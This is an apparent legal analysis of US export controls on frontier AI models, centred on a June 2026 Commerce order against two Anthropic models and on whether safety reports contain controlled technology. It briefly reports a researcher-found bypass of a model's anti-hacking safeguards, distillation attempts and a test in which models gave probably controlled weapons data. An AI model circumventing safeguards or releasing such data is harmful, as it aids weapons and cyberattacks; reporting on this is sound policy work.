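SB 53 and the federal entry, ECCN 4E091, coexisted for less than eleven months. Even if BIS had been enforcing the entry, a developer could have complied with both, because SB 53 did not require anyone to hand over weights and the entry restricted only weights. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect after the entry's removal, so a developer cannot cite the entry as a reason to withhold information under either law.

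### What the list controls now

The November 2026 rule is mostly about chips. Companies in China that cannot buy advanced American chips have been able to rent time on them in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also tightens the checks that chip manufacturers must make on some chip designers.

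These controls make it harder for a Chinese company to train a powerful model, but they do not stop an American company from sending it a finished model. Neither the summary at the start of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's outline of the changes lists a new control on weights. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still revise the rule.

Closed weights are still subject to some export controls. Weights in the United States would ordinarily fall into the catch-all class, EAR99, because they have no entry of their own. A developer could need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, to a company on a federal blacklist, or to someone it knows will use them for a prohibited purpose, such as building certain weapons. These restrictions apply regardless of how many operations were used to train the model.

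BIS could put weights back on the list quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to propose a regulation and take comments before it takes effect. BIS used that exemption in January 2025, when it issued the diffusion rule before asking for comments, although it gave companies four months to comply. The government can also act against a single company without changing the list, as it did in June 2026 with its order on two of Anthropic's models.

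## What did the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models put under control?

The order covered two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a federal licence to send either model abroad or release it to a foreign person, even inside the United States. Both the government and Anthropic acted as though the licence requirement also applied to letting foreign persons use the models over the internet, which BIS had not previously treated as an export. Published accounts of the order do not suggest that it covered safety reports about the models.

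### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share the same weights, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In its launch post, Anthropic described Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any model.

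Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which applied the licence requirement until further notice to every country and to every foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

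These rules broadly define a foreign person as an organisation incorporated abroad or anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. The order therefore applied to some of Anthropic's researchers.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

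The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass could help make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models already on the market could do the same things.

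On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier to block the reported technique. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

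### The two legal grounds

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had already used is-informed letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Those letters concern particular customers and often come before a broader public rule. BIS sent some to the chip designer Nvidia in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader because it applied to every foreign customer and employee.

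Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control certain emerging technologies, and the text on GovInfo allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore explicitly approved this kind of letter, which is the best textual argument for what Lutnick did. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

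But the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires a process with public notice and comment. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so it seems unlikely that such a process had identified it by name. The government might argue that it had already identified some broader category of AI technology, but no published account of the letter mentions one.

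The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk of a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries. BIS's published text lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with the countries in two restricted groups, which include Iran and North Korea. The end use must involve developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on military items in support of a military intelligence organisation. A Russian military intelligence unit using a model to help maintain a listed weapon would seem to fit.

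The order applied everywhere, so a Canadian programmer in Toronto needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The government can reply that section 744.22(b) also covers the risk of diversion. Someone working for Chinese military intelligence could open an account in Canada, or use a Canadian customer's account, so a ban limited to China might be easy to evade. Lutnick's later letters referred to "diversion risks". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

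The diversion argument seems strong enough to justify controls on some customers outside the named countries. It is a weaker argument for controls on all such customers, including allied governments, because the provision refers to "specific" exports.

### Was using the model an export?

Suppose the programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in some code. Her question goes to a server, which sends back an answer but not the weights. Anthropic has exported the model only if letting her use it counts as sending it to her or releasing it.

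BIS's long-standing view that remote use of software is not an export rests on three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says were still on BIS's website in June 2026. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Its sponsors presumably thought BIS lacked that power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

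According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick's June letter covered sending or taking the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The letter's wording does not make clear whether he meant to control remote use at all. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have obeyed by keeping the weights on American servers and away from foreign employees, while customers abroad continued to use the model remotely.

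That reading became hard to maintain after 26 June. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's second letter, which permitted trusted partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". The partners would not have needed permission if access had never required a licence. Anthropic's broader reading was also safer, given the threat of prosecution.

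Harvard Law Review's essay makes a textual argument against treating access as an export. Inside the United States, the EAR's deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that the mere possibility of accessing technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code, so she seems to receive less than someone who gets an ordinary program's object code.

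The government's best answer is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Done well, this can reproduce some of the original model's abilities without copying its weights. Anthropic's launch post said the company had found large-scale attempts to distil its models, and that Fable 5 had a classifier to stop them. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said that nobody in government had raised the issue.

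Distillation is a good reason to want controls on access, but it is weaker evidence that the existing rules provide them. BIS's January 2025 rule on model weights already addressed training on another model's outputs, yet it still let people abroad send questions to closed American models. The object-code comparison supports the same conclusion, because reverse engineering can also recover something the developer never handed over.

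Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government than most of the lawyers who wrote about the order. On 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, he wrote that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework". He considered three things the government might be controlling.

Rozenshtein argued that weights fit the export rules best, but that a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and not ordinary users. The government might instead be controlling dangerous outputs. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, the answer itself could be "technology", and the user certainly receives it. A ban on all foreign access was the hardest to defend, and Rozenshtein thought the government would have to justify it as a precaution by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the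 dangerous answers.

The output theory avoids the difficulty about release, but it fits the June letter badly. As Harvard Law Review notes, Lutnick named two models and did not identify any outputs or the controlled items they would help someone make. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with controlled items. A licence requirement for cyberattack instructions would not explain why Anthropic also had to stop foreigners from using the models for ordinary tasks, such as writing a cover letter.

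There is also a policy argument for acting before the law is clear. Hoefer notes that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. This supports giving someone the power to stop a release quickly. Anthropic itself said in its 12 June statement that the government should have such a power, under a fair process set out in statute.

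### Questions in Congress and the lawsuit

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain the order. Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains their twelve questions. The members wanted to know every legal authority he relied on, what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models had the same capability. They also asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as emerging technology, and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers. They requested a reply by 26 June, which was also the day of the second letter.

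Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed some of this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He also said that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence decision, does not need approval from other departments. That may be correct, but it does not answer the members' question about whether the statute requires Commerce to first identify the technology through a public process.

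The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion's products depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

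Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore did not rule on whether using a model remotely is an export, or whether Lutnick could rely on either of his two provisions.

### Did the order cover documents?

Harvard Law Review quotes Lutnick's licence requirement as applying to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", which must include the weights. Mayer Brown think the order may have gone further and treated the model itself as the controlled item, which Commerce had never done. Even on that reading, a report of a model's test results is not the model, because a reader cannot use it to query the model.

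Anthropic had already published such a report, dated 9 June, the day of release. The *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 300 pages. It summarizes the company's tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, describes how outside evaluators took part, and discusses whether the model might act against its developer's wishes. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize these subjects by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Whatever the order covered, it came too late to stop Anthropic from meeting that deadline.

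The card's list of changes also shows corrections dated 25 June, while the order was still in force. Anthropic changed its description of one risk from "low" to "very low", fixed a link and corrected the account of a benchmark. The company had shut off its most valuable products within hours to avoid breaking the order, so it is unlikely to have kept revising a public document that it thought the order covered. The corrections are better evidence of how Anthropic understood the order than of how Commerce did, because officials may not have considered the system card.

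The order could still have affected what future reports contain. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. An evaluator that can't finish its tests has fewer results to give the developer, which leaves the developer less to summarize. This would not violate SB 53, which does not require outside evaluation.

### Did any state report fall due?

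Only California's law was in force in June 2026. Anthropic may have had to send the state a quarterly summary of risks from internal use around then, since a three-month schedule starting on 1 January would have made one due at the end of June. Anthropic's schedule does not appear to be public.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the reported bypass. The law requires a report only after an incident such as an injury, a catastrophe or a model deceiving its developer, and finding a way around a safeguard does not by itself involve any of these. If Anthropic had learned of a reportable incident on 12 June, its 15-day reporting deadline would have been 27 June, while the export controls on Fable 5 were still in place.

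Adding the new classifier may not have required Anthropic to publish another transparency report. A developer must publish one when it deploys a substantially modified frontier model, but Anthropic describes classifiers as separate systems that monitor the main model, so adding one would not obviously modify the model itself. In any case, Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the order had ended.

Neither Anthropic nor California officials are known to have said publicly how the order affected the company's state filings, and there is no public record that Anthropic delayed or censored a filing because of it. The episode therefore offers no example of a developer facing a conflict between state disclosure laws and federal export controls.

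### How a letter could create a conflict overnight

A developer can check the federal control list before it publishes a report, but on the afternoon of 12 June Anthropic could not have learned from it that a few hours later it would need a licence for every foreign user. The list's only entry for model weights dated from January 2025. BIS was not enforcing that entry, and it did not cover access to a running model.

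BIS can act this quickly because its power under section 744.22(b) extends to "any item subject to the EAR", including items that normally need no licence for most countries. BIS does not have to propose a rule. The government does not publish the letter, so other developers may not know that it exists. They can go on exporting similar items because the requirement applies only to the company that received the letter.

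Lutnick's letter covered models, but a future letter could cover information. For example, BIS could tell a developer that it needs a licence to give any foreign person the unpublished results of a model's cybersecurity tests. From January 2027, the developer might have 72 hours to report an incident to New York, and might need some of those results to explain it. If a foreign national would read the report, the developer could need a federal licence before that deadline. BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

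New York's officials could not find this restriction on the control list. They would have to rely on the developer to tell them about the letter, and might reasonably ask to see it before accepting a less detailed report. Anthropic disclosed its order the same evening, but it had little choice, because hundreds of millions of people could no longer use Fable 5. A developer whose letter covered only test results could comply without the public noticing.

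For the letter to be lawful, the results would still have to be information that the EAR cover, and BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk of the kind described in section 744.22. A developer could not count on the protection for "informational materials" in the emergency-powers statute behind many American sanctions because, as Harvard Law Review notes, the EAR have no equivalent limit.

BIS has a more public option than letters. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to specify which technical features make a model subject to control. Developers and state officials could then read the same rule. For now, BIS seems content to keep letters available. Kessler told the House hearing that developers now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they skip the voluntary process for sharing new ones with the government before release.

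## Can a safety report contain export-controlled technology?

A safety report can contain export-controlled technology, but most of what developers publish is too general to qualify. The passages that could qualify are those that reproduce material from the safety tests themselves, such as a laboratory method or an explanation of how to build a cyberattack. A dangerous subject alone does not make a passage controlled. Ten pages on how well a model answers questions about anthrax may contain no controlled technology, but adding one sentence that supplies a missing laboratory step could change that.

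### The four questions

The EAR control information because of its connection with an item. The main rule, which the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces, applies to technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use something on the control list. A lawyer checking a passage in a safety report would therefore need to answer four questions:

1. Does the passage concern an item on the control list, such as a named virus or an advanced chip?
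2. Is the information "necessary" for developing, producing or using that item?
3. Is it "required", meaning "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions"?
4. Does sending it to this country or person need a licence?

"Required" is narrower than "necessary". BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, gives the example of a product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer using techniques A, B and C can reach at most 399 MHz. Adding D and E lets the product run at 400 MHz or faster. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though the manufacturer uses all five techniques to make the faster version.

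Some entries have no performance figure, such as the one for human and animal pathogens, which lists organisms by name. For these entries, BIS relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. In its example of military aircraft, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" counts as required, "regardless of significance". By the same logic, a minor technique that matters only for growing a listed virus could count as required technology, but instructions for sterilising glassware would not, since every laboratory needs them.

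"Development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research and testing prototypes. "Use" means operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing an item. Some technology entries cover only one or two of development, production and use, so the lawyer also has to check the entry's wording.

Whether sharing a controlled passage requires a licence depends on the recipient. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart* has a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control, and an X means that an exporter needs a licence or an exception. The chart is easy to apply to an email, but a report on the open web can reach readers in any country, so a single X could mean that the publisher needs a licence or an exception, unless publishing the passage takes it outside the EAR.

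### When unlisted information needs a licence

Information that fails the "required" test can still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and arms control, notes that export controls can apply to unlisted items for either reason.

These rules vary in breadth. For most of the countries it covers, the EAR's rule on military end uses applies only to the items listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited against Anthropic can cover any item subject to the EAR. BIS (2023) also describes the restrictions it introduced in October 2022 on exports for supercomputers and chipmaking in China. An American engineer who helped a Chinese laboratory set up a supercomputer could need a licence for the advice, even if it included no listed technology.

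Such rules often depend on what the exporter knows. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and infers that awareness when someone consciously disregards the facts or avoids learning them. The engineer knows who is getting the advice and why. A developer that posts a system card knows that Chinese military researchers can read it, but this seems too general to count as knowledge that a particular passage will probably contribute to a forbidden project. The developer would lose that defence if BIS sent it an is-informed letter.

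Another rule applies to US persons wherever they are. According to Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, they may not provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. The three lawyers argue that a safety researcher who gets a model to describe steps towards such a weapon should not count as breaking this rule, because testing a model to prevent misuse is very different from making a weapon. They want BIS to confirm this.

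### Going through a real report

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a useful test case because it contains most of the material at issue. A frontier AI framework adds the company's policies on governance, thresholds and security. The table shows how the control list applies to both kinds of document.

| Part of the report | Usually not listed technology | Possibly listed technology, with its ECCN |
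|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who must approve a release | Nothing likely |
| Capability thresholds | The ability that would make a model too dangerous | Nothing likely |
| Benchmark scores | Percentages and comparisons with experts | Test questions or model answers printed beside the scores |
| Training compute and hardware | Total operations, number of chips | Unpublished designs for advanced chips (3E001) or AI servers (4E001) |
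| Protection of weights | Access rules, the fact that the weights are encrypted | Unpublished design of an encryption system (5E002) |
| Biological results | Success rates, specialists' ratings | How to produce a listed pathogen or toxin (1E001) or dispose of one (1E351) |
| Chemical results | Success rates, specialists' ratings | How to produce a listed precursor (1E001) or build a plant for it (1E350) |
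| Software vulnerabilities | The affected product, how often the model succeeded | How to develop an exploit (4E001.c) or a tool for delivering one (4E001.a) |

Governance text, such as a rule that a committee must approve each release, does not concern any listed item. A capability threshold may mention biological weapons, but it describes an outcome. For example, it may classify a model as too dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, without explaining how to make one.

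Benchmark scores would fall at most into EAR99, where most exports need no licence. The objection is better here, since "development" includes testing prototypes and a model's scores could arguably be technology for developing it. But ECCN 4E091, the entry BIS created for closed models, covered only their weights. The number of operations used in training would also fall into EAR99 at most.

Details about hardware need more care. The AI diffusion rule on GovInfo lists advanced AI chips and the computers built from them under codes 3A090.a and 4A090.a. Saying that a company trained its model on 100,000 such chips does not help anyone manufacture one. A company that designs its own chips could disclose controlled technology if it explained an unpublished circuit design to show how efficiently it trained the model, but a safety report has little need for that detail.

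A developer can say in its framework that it encrypts its weights and requires two employees to approve access to them, without explaining how to build the encryption system. The developer would probably leave out that kind of detail anyway, since it could help a thief.

### Results on biological and chemical weapons

Biological results are harder to classify because evaluators have to produce dangerous information, or something close to it, to find out whether a model can produce it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe Anthropic tests in which the model designs pathogen sequences and drafts matching laboratory protocols. In others, it answers short questions, engineers harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones, or discusses weapon ideas with an evaluator at length.

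Each test produces a result and a record of what the model wrote. For example, a model might complete 31 of 50 tasks about growing a listed virus and write plans that specialists prefer to those of graduate students. That result is alarming, but it would not help a reader grow the virus. A breakdown showing that the model did well at planning and badly at troubleshooting would probably not be controlled technology either. But a complete protocol in the record, with the conditions that make the virus grow, could be production technology under ECCN 1E001.

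The hardest passages to judge give more detail than a test score but less than a full protocol. To show that the model gave real help, a developer might report that it spotted the mistake in a failed experiment and suggested a fix. If the fix is specific to the listed virus and unpublished, that sentence may contain the one detail "peculiarly responsible" for success. A reviewer therefore can't clear a passage just because it is short.

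Testing with a harmless organism makes a report less likely to contain controlled technology, since a method for growing an unlisted organism does not usually concern a controlled item. But BIS notes that different products can share required technology. If the same unpublished technique is what makes a listed pathogen grow, it may still be controlled even when the test uses a harmless relative.

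The reviewer also needs the current list, because a passage that passed review in one year's system card could fail in the next. In December 2024, BIS gave the toxin neosaxitoxin its own line in ECCN 1C351, the entry for human and animal pathogens and toxins (BIS, 2024). BIS has also added 24 precursors to ECCN 1C350 in a single rule, and that entry also covers mixtures in which at least one of those chemicals makes up 30% or more of the weight.

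Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination. Until a December 2023 rule, BIS required a licence to send listed pathogens, toxins and related technology to any country, including fellow members of the Australia Group, 43 governments that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports (BIS, 2023). Bloomfield and colleagues report that exporters can now send certain biological technologies to the group's members without a licence. A developer could therefore email some protocols to a Canadian specialist without a licence, but would need one for a specialist from outside the group.

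That relief does not extend to information under the State Department's rules, the ITAR. A guide from RPI, an American university, quotes the US Munitions List entry for biological agents modified "for the purpose of increasing their capability to produce casualties". Sharing technical data about such an agent with almost any foreign recipient requires authorisation. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the ITAR exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude information about biological agents. A developer should check for ITAR material first, because a passage about altering a pathogen to make it more lethal might not fall under the EAR.

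### Software vulnerabilities and exploits

A report on cyber risk might include a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) say that the agency's cybersecurity entries cover unpublished information about how to develop exploit code, but not the code itself, even if it is unpublished.

The relevant entry, ECCN 4E001.c, covers technology for developing "intrusion software". BIS defines this as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) lists national security and anti-terrorism as the entry's reasons for control.

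BIS says that naming vulnerable products and describing attackers' tactics does not fall under these controls, so a system card could report that the model found a flaw in a popular web browser and wrote a working exploit in three of ten attempts. If the card also explained, step by step, how the model got from the flaw to the exploit, that explanation could be listed technology. Printing the exploit without the explanation might be lawful, though irresponsible if the flaw was still unpatched.

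Exploit code can fall under other controls. BIS warns that military exploits for offensive operations may come under the ITAR. Software that breaks encryption is listed under 5D002, and know-how for making it is listed under 5E002. Tools for generating, controlling or delivering exploits are listed under 4D004.

This last entry could matter for AI evaluations because testers often connect a model to software that lets it run commands and attack a practice network. If someone specially designed that software to generate and deliver exploits, 4D004 might cover it, and instructions for building it might fall under 4E001.a. The entry would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose system for running AI agents or to a general-purpose model, and Lutnick did not rely on it when he restricted Anthropic's.

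BIS's controls allow ordinary security work. BIS says that after public comments on an earlier proposal, the United States renegotiated the controls with the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that had agreed to them. Since December 2017, the group's controls have excluded technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. A developer can explain an exploit to the company that has to fix the flaw. The exclusion would not cover sharing that explanation with the general readership of a system card, most of whom have no part in fixing the flaw.

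A licence exception often covers other recipients. A developer could usually share exploit technology with a private evaluator in Britain, or with the British government, without applying for a licence. The exception does not apply if the developer knows or has reason to know that someone will use the technology to break into systems without permission.

### The Law Reform Institute's test

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of whether models actually produce export-controlled information. The Law Reform Institute, an American non-profit, worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under the ITAR. They asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled technical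 data in at least one category.

The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around the model's safeguards, so a determined user might have obtained more.

The result is a proof of concept with several limitations. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a roadmap, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. It did not measure how often the models produced such information, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. "Probably controlled" was the testers' assessment, not an official ruling. The test was about the ITAR, so it does not directly show that the models produced technology controlled under the EAR. The essay mentions neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5, and the models it describes were probably less capable than today's.

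Accuracy also affects whether information is controlled, because the EAR's definition covers information "necessary" for making or using an item, and a protocol that could never work is not necessary for making anything. But a mostly wrong answer can contain one correct and unpublished detail, and a reviewer may need a specialist to find it. Just Security says that classifying technical information typically takes hours of expert work.

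### Scores and transcripts

The institute's essay shows how to report a dangerous capability safely. It states that all four developers' models failed in at least one category but leaves out the questions and answers. Such a summary could still be useful to a state official, and state law normally requires only a summary.

Full transcripts could contain export-controlled technology, because copying a model's answer into an appendix also copies any controlled information in it. The transcripts that best prove a model is dangerous are the most likely to need a licence, though transcripts of its failures are mostly harmless.

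The same problem can arise even when the model fails. Evaluators need the correct answer to mark a response about producing a toxin, so the marking scheme may contain controlled technology. Detailed prompts can also contain it if a specialist has included unpublished knowledge to test whether the model can take the next step. Bloomfield and colleagues list prompts, testing protocols and evaluation reports among the materials that could fall under export rules.

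The EAR exclude information from public sources, and that exclusion will often cover a model's answers, particularly when they repeat a textbook. But Just Security points out that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, and argues that giving an answer to one user does not make it public. A reviewer would have to look for the specific information in published work, and could not assume it was there just because the model was trained on the internet.

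### Who exports a model's answer?

Just Security argues that the same reasoning applies to ordinary use of a model. If someone in China asks an American model for controlled technology and gets it, that is an export to the user, and for a closed model the essay treats the developer as the exporter. The EAR define an exporter as the person with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item, and the developer decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil liability is strict (the government need not prove intent), so a developer might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

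This argument is weakest on the question of control. A developer chooses its model's safeguards but does not choose or review each answer, whereas an engineer who emails drawings abroad knows what is in them. But it would be odd if a company could avoid responsibility by automating the sending. BIS's view that remote use of software is not an export doesn't settle the matter, because here the user also receives the text the software produces. According to Just Security, neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on this.

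If the theory is right, a developer has a strong reason to test thoroughly, since it needs to know what its model might export. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point, although most of their article is about how export rules hinder testing.

### Why developers have complained about testing

Evaluators often share their raw material with foreign colleagues long before anyone publishes a report. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, many of the best biosecurity specialists are foreign nationals. Getting permission to share controlled information with them can take a month or more, but companies want to finish their evaluations within weeks. A company might respond by using only American testers or by testing less, and either choice would weaken the results it reports.

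Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, so their article and the institute's test are not independent evidence that evaluation material is controlled. Some support comes from industry. In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked BIS and the State Department either to give general permission for exports and deemed exports in safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies did not need permission. OpenAI had an interest in lighter regulation, but it would have had little reason to ask if its lawyers were sure the material was outside the rules.

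The request was about sharing information with "vetted personnel" during testing. In the same letter, written less than a month after Newsom signed SB 53, Lehane also criticised state regulation of national security. He did not say that publishing a safety report or filing one with a state would break export law.

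## Does publishing controlled technology break export law?

Publishing controlled technology does not normally break the Commerce Department's export rules (the EAR). Once a developer posts unclassified information on a public website, the EAR no longer cover it, and BIS has long said that publishing it needs no licence either. A developer can still break the EAR by privately sharing the material before it is published, or by sharing passages it cut from the public version. The State Department's rules on military items are stricter.

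### What counts as published

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the exclusion as it stood in August 2026. Unclassified technology or software counts as "published", and so falls outside the EAR, once it "has been made available to the public" and readers are free to pass it on. The examples include library books, subscriptions that anyone can buy, talks at open conferences and posts on public websites.

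Material can count as published even if nobody reads it. In FAQs from 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security discusses a doctoral thesis on a controlled technology. If the thesis is readily available in the university library, the author can send a copy to a colleague overseas without a licence. If it isn't, she may need one. Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a developer can keep its copyright notice on a system card. But a developer that shows a report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement has not published it.

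### Does a developer need permission to publish?

The words "has been made available" leave it unclear whether publishing controlled technology is itself an export. Suppose a system card contains an unpublished method for growing a listed virus. The method is controlled technology until the developer makes the page public. A reader in Beijing who opens the page a minute later is reading a method that is already published. But a strict lawyer could argue that the developer exported the method by making the page public, while it was still controlled, and so needed a licence first.

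By 2001, BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, had taken the position that publishing controlled technology did not require a licence. The regulations then included a supplement of questions and answers, with one question from a scientist who planned to publish a paper in a foreign journal. Her subject was on the control list, and exporting the technology required a licence for every country except Canada. The bureau answered that she did not need a licence to send the paper to her publisher, because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Another answer, on when staff at a government research centre would need a licence to share unpublished results, made an exception for sharing them "to publish or otherwise make the information public".

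BIS removed the supplement in a 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. Thirty commenters objected because they worried that answers on a website would carry less weight and that BIS could change its interpretation without making a new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). BIS replied that the answers only illustrated the regulations and that it would move all of them to its website. The resulting FAQs repeat the answer about the foreign journal, including the words "made public by the transaction in question".

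The guidance therefore survived, but it is no longer part of the regulations. A developer that followed it would have a good defence, since a court would be reluctant to let an agency punish someone for following its published advice. But BIS can quickly change guidance on a web page, and the scientist's paper differs somewhat from a company's 300-page system card.

The 2016 rule provides firmer support. One commenter complained that, under the proposed definition, publishing controlled technology would be enough to free it from control. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because the website might be obscure and the definition did not say how long the post had to stay up. BIS responded by confirming that technology published in any of the ways section 734.7 describes is not subject to the EAR, rather than by requiring permission to publish.

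The strict reading also fits oddly with section 734.7, which treats a manuscript as published when its author submits it to a foreign journal intending it to become public if accepted. If publishing needed a licence, a physicist could send a controlled paper to an editor in Beijing without asking BIS, but would need permission before the journal printed it.

### Reports posted under state law

A developer that posts a framework or transparency report on its website, as SB 53 requires, is publishing it in the sense of section 734.7. The section does not distinguish between voluntary publication and publication required by a state. So even if a report contains a controlled laboratory method, posting it should not violate the EAR, and the developer does not have to check the country chart for every place where someone might read it.

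The exclusion does not excuse earlier transfers. If the developer emailed the method to a foreign evaluator in May without a required licence, publishing it in June would not make the May email lawful.

Other laws and promises still apply. The 2001 guidance warned that a researcher who published in breach of a government grant could face penalties under other laws. A developer that had promised a federal agency to keep joint test results confidential could have a similar problem. BIS also acknowledged in 2016 that its definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, such as a thief, and said other laws deal with those cases.

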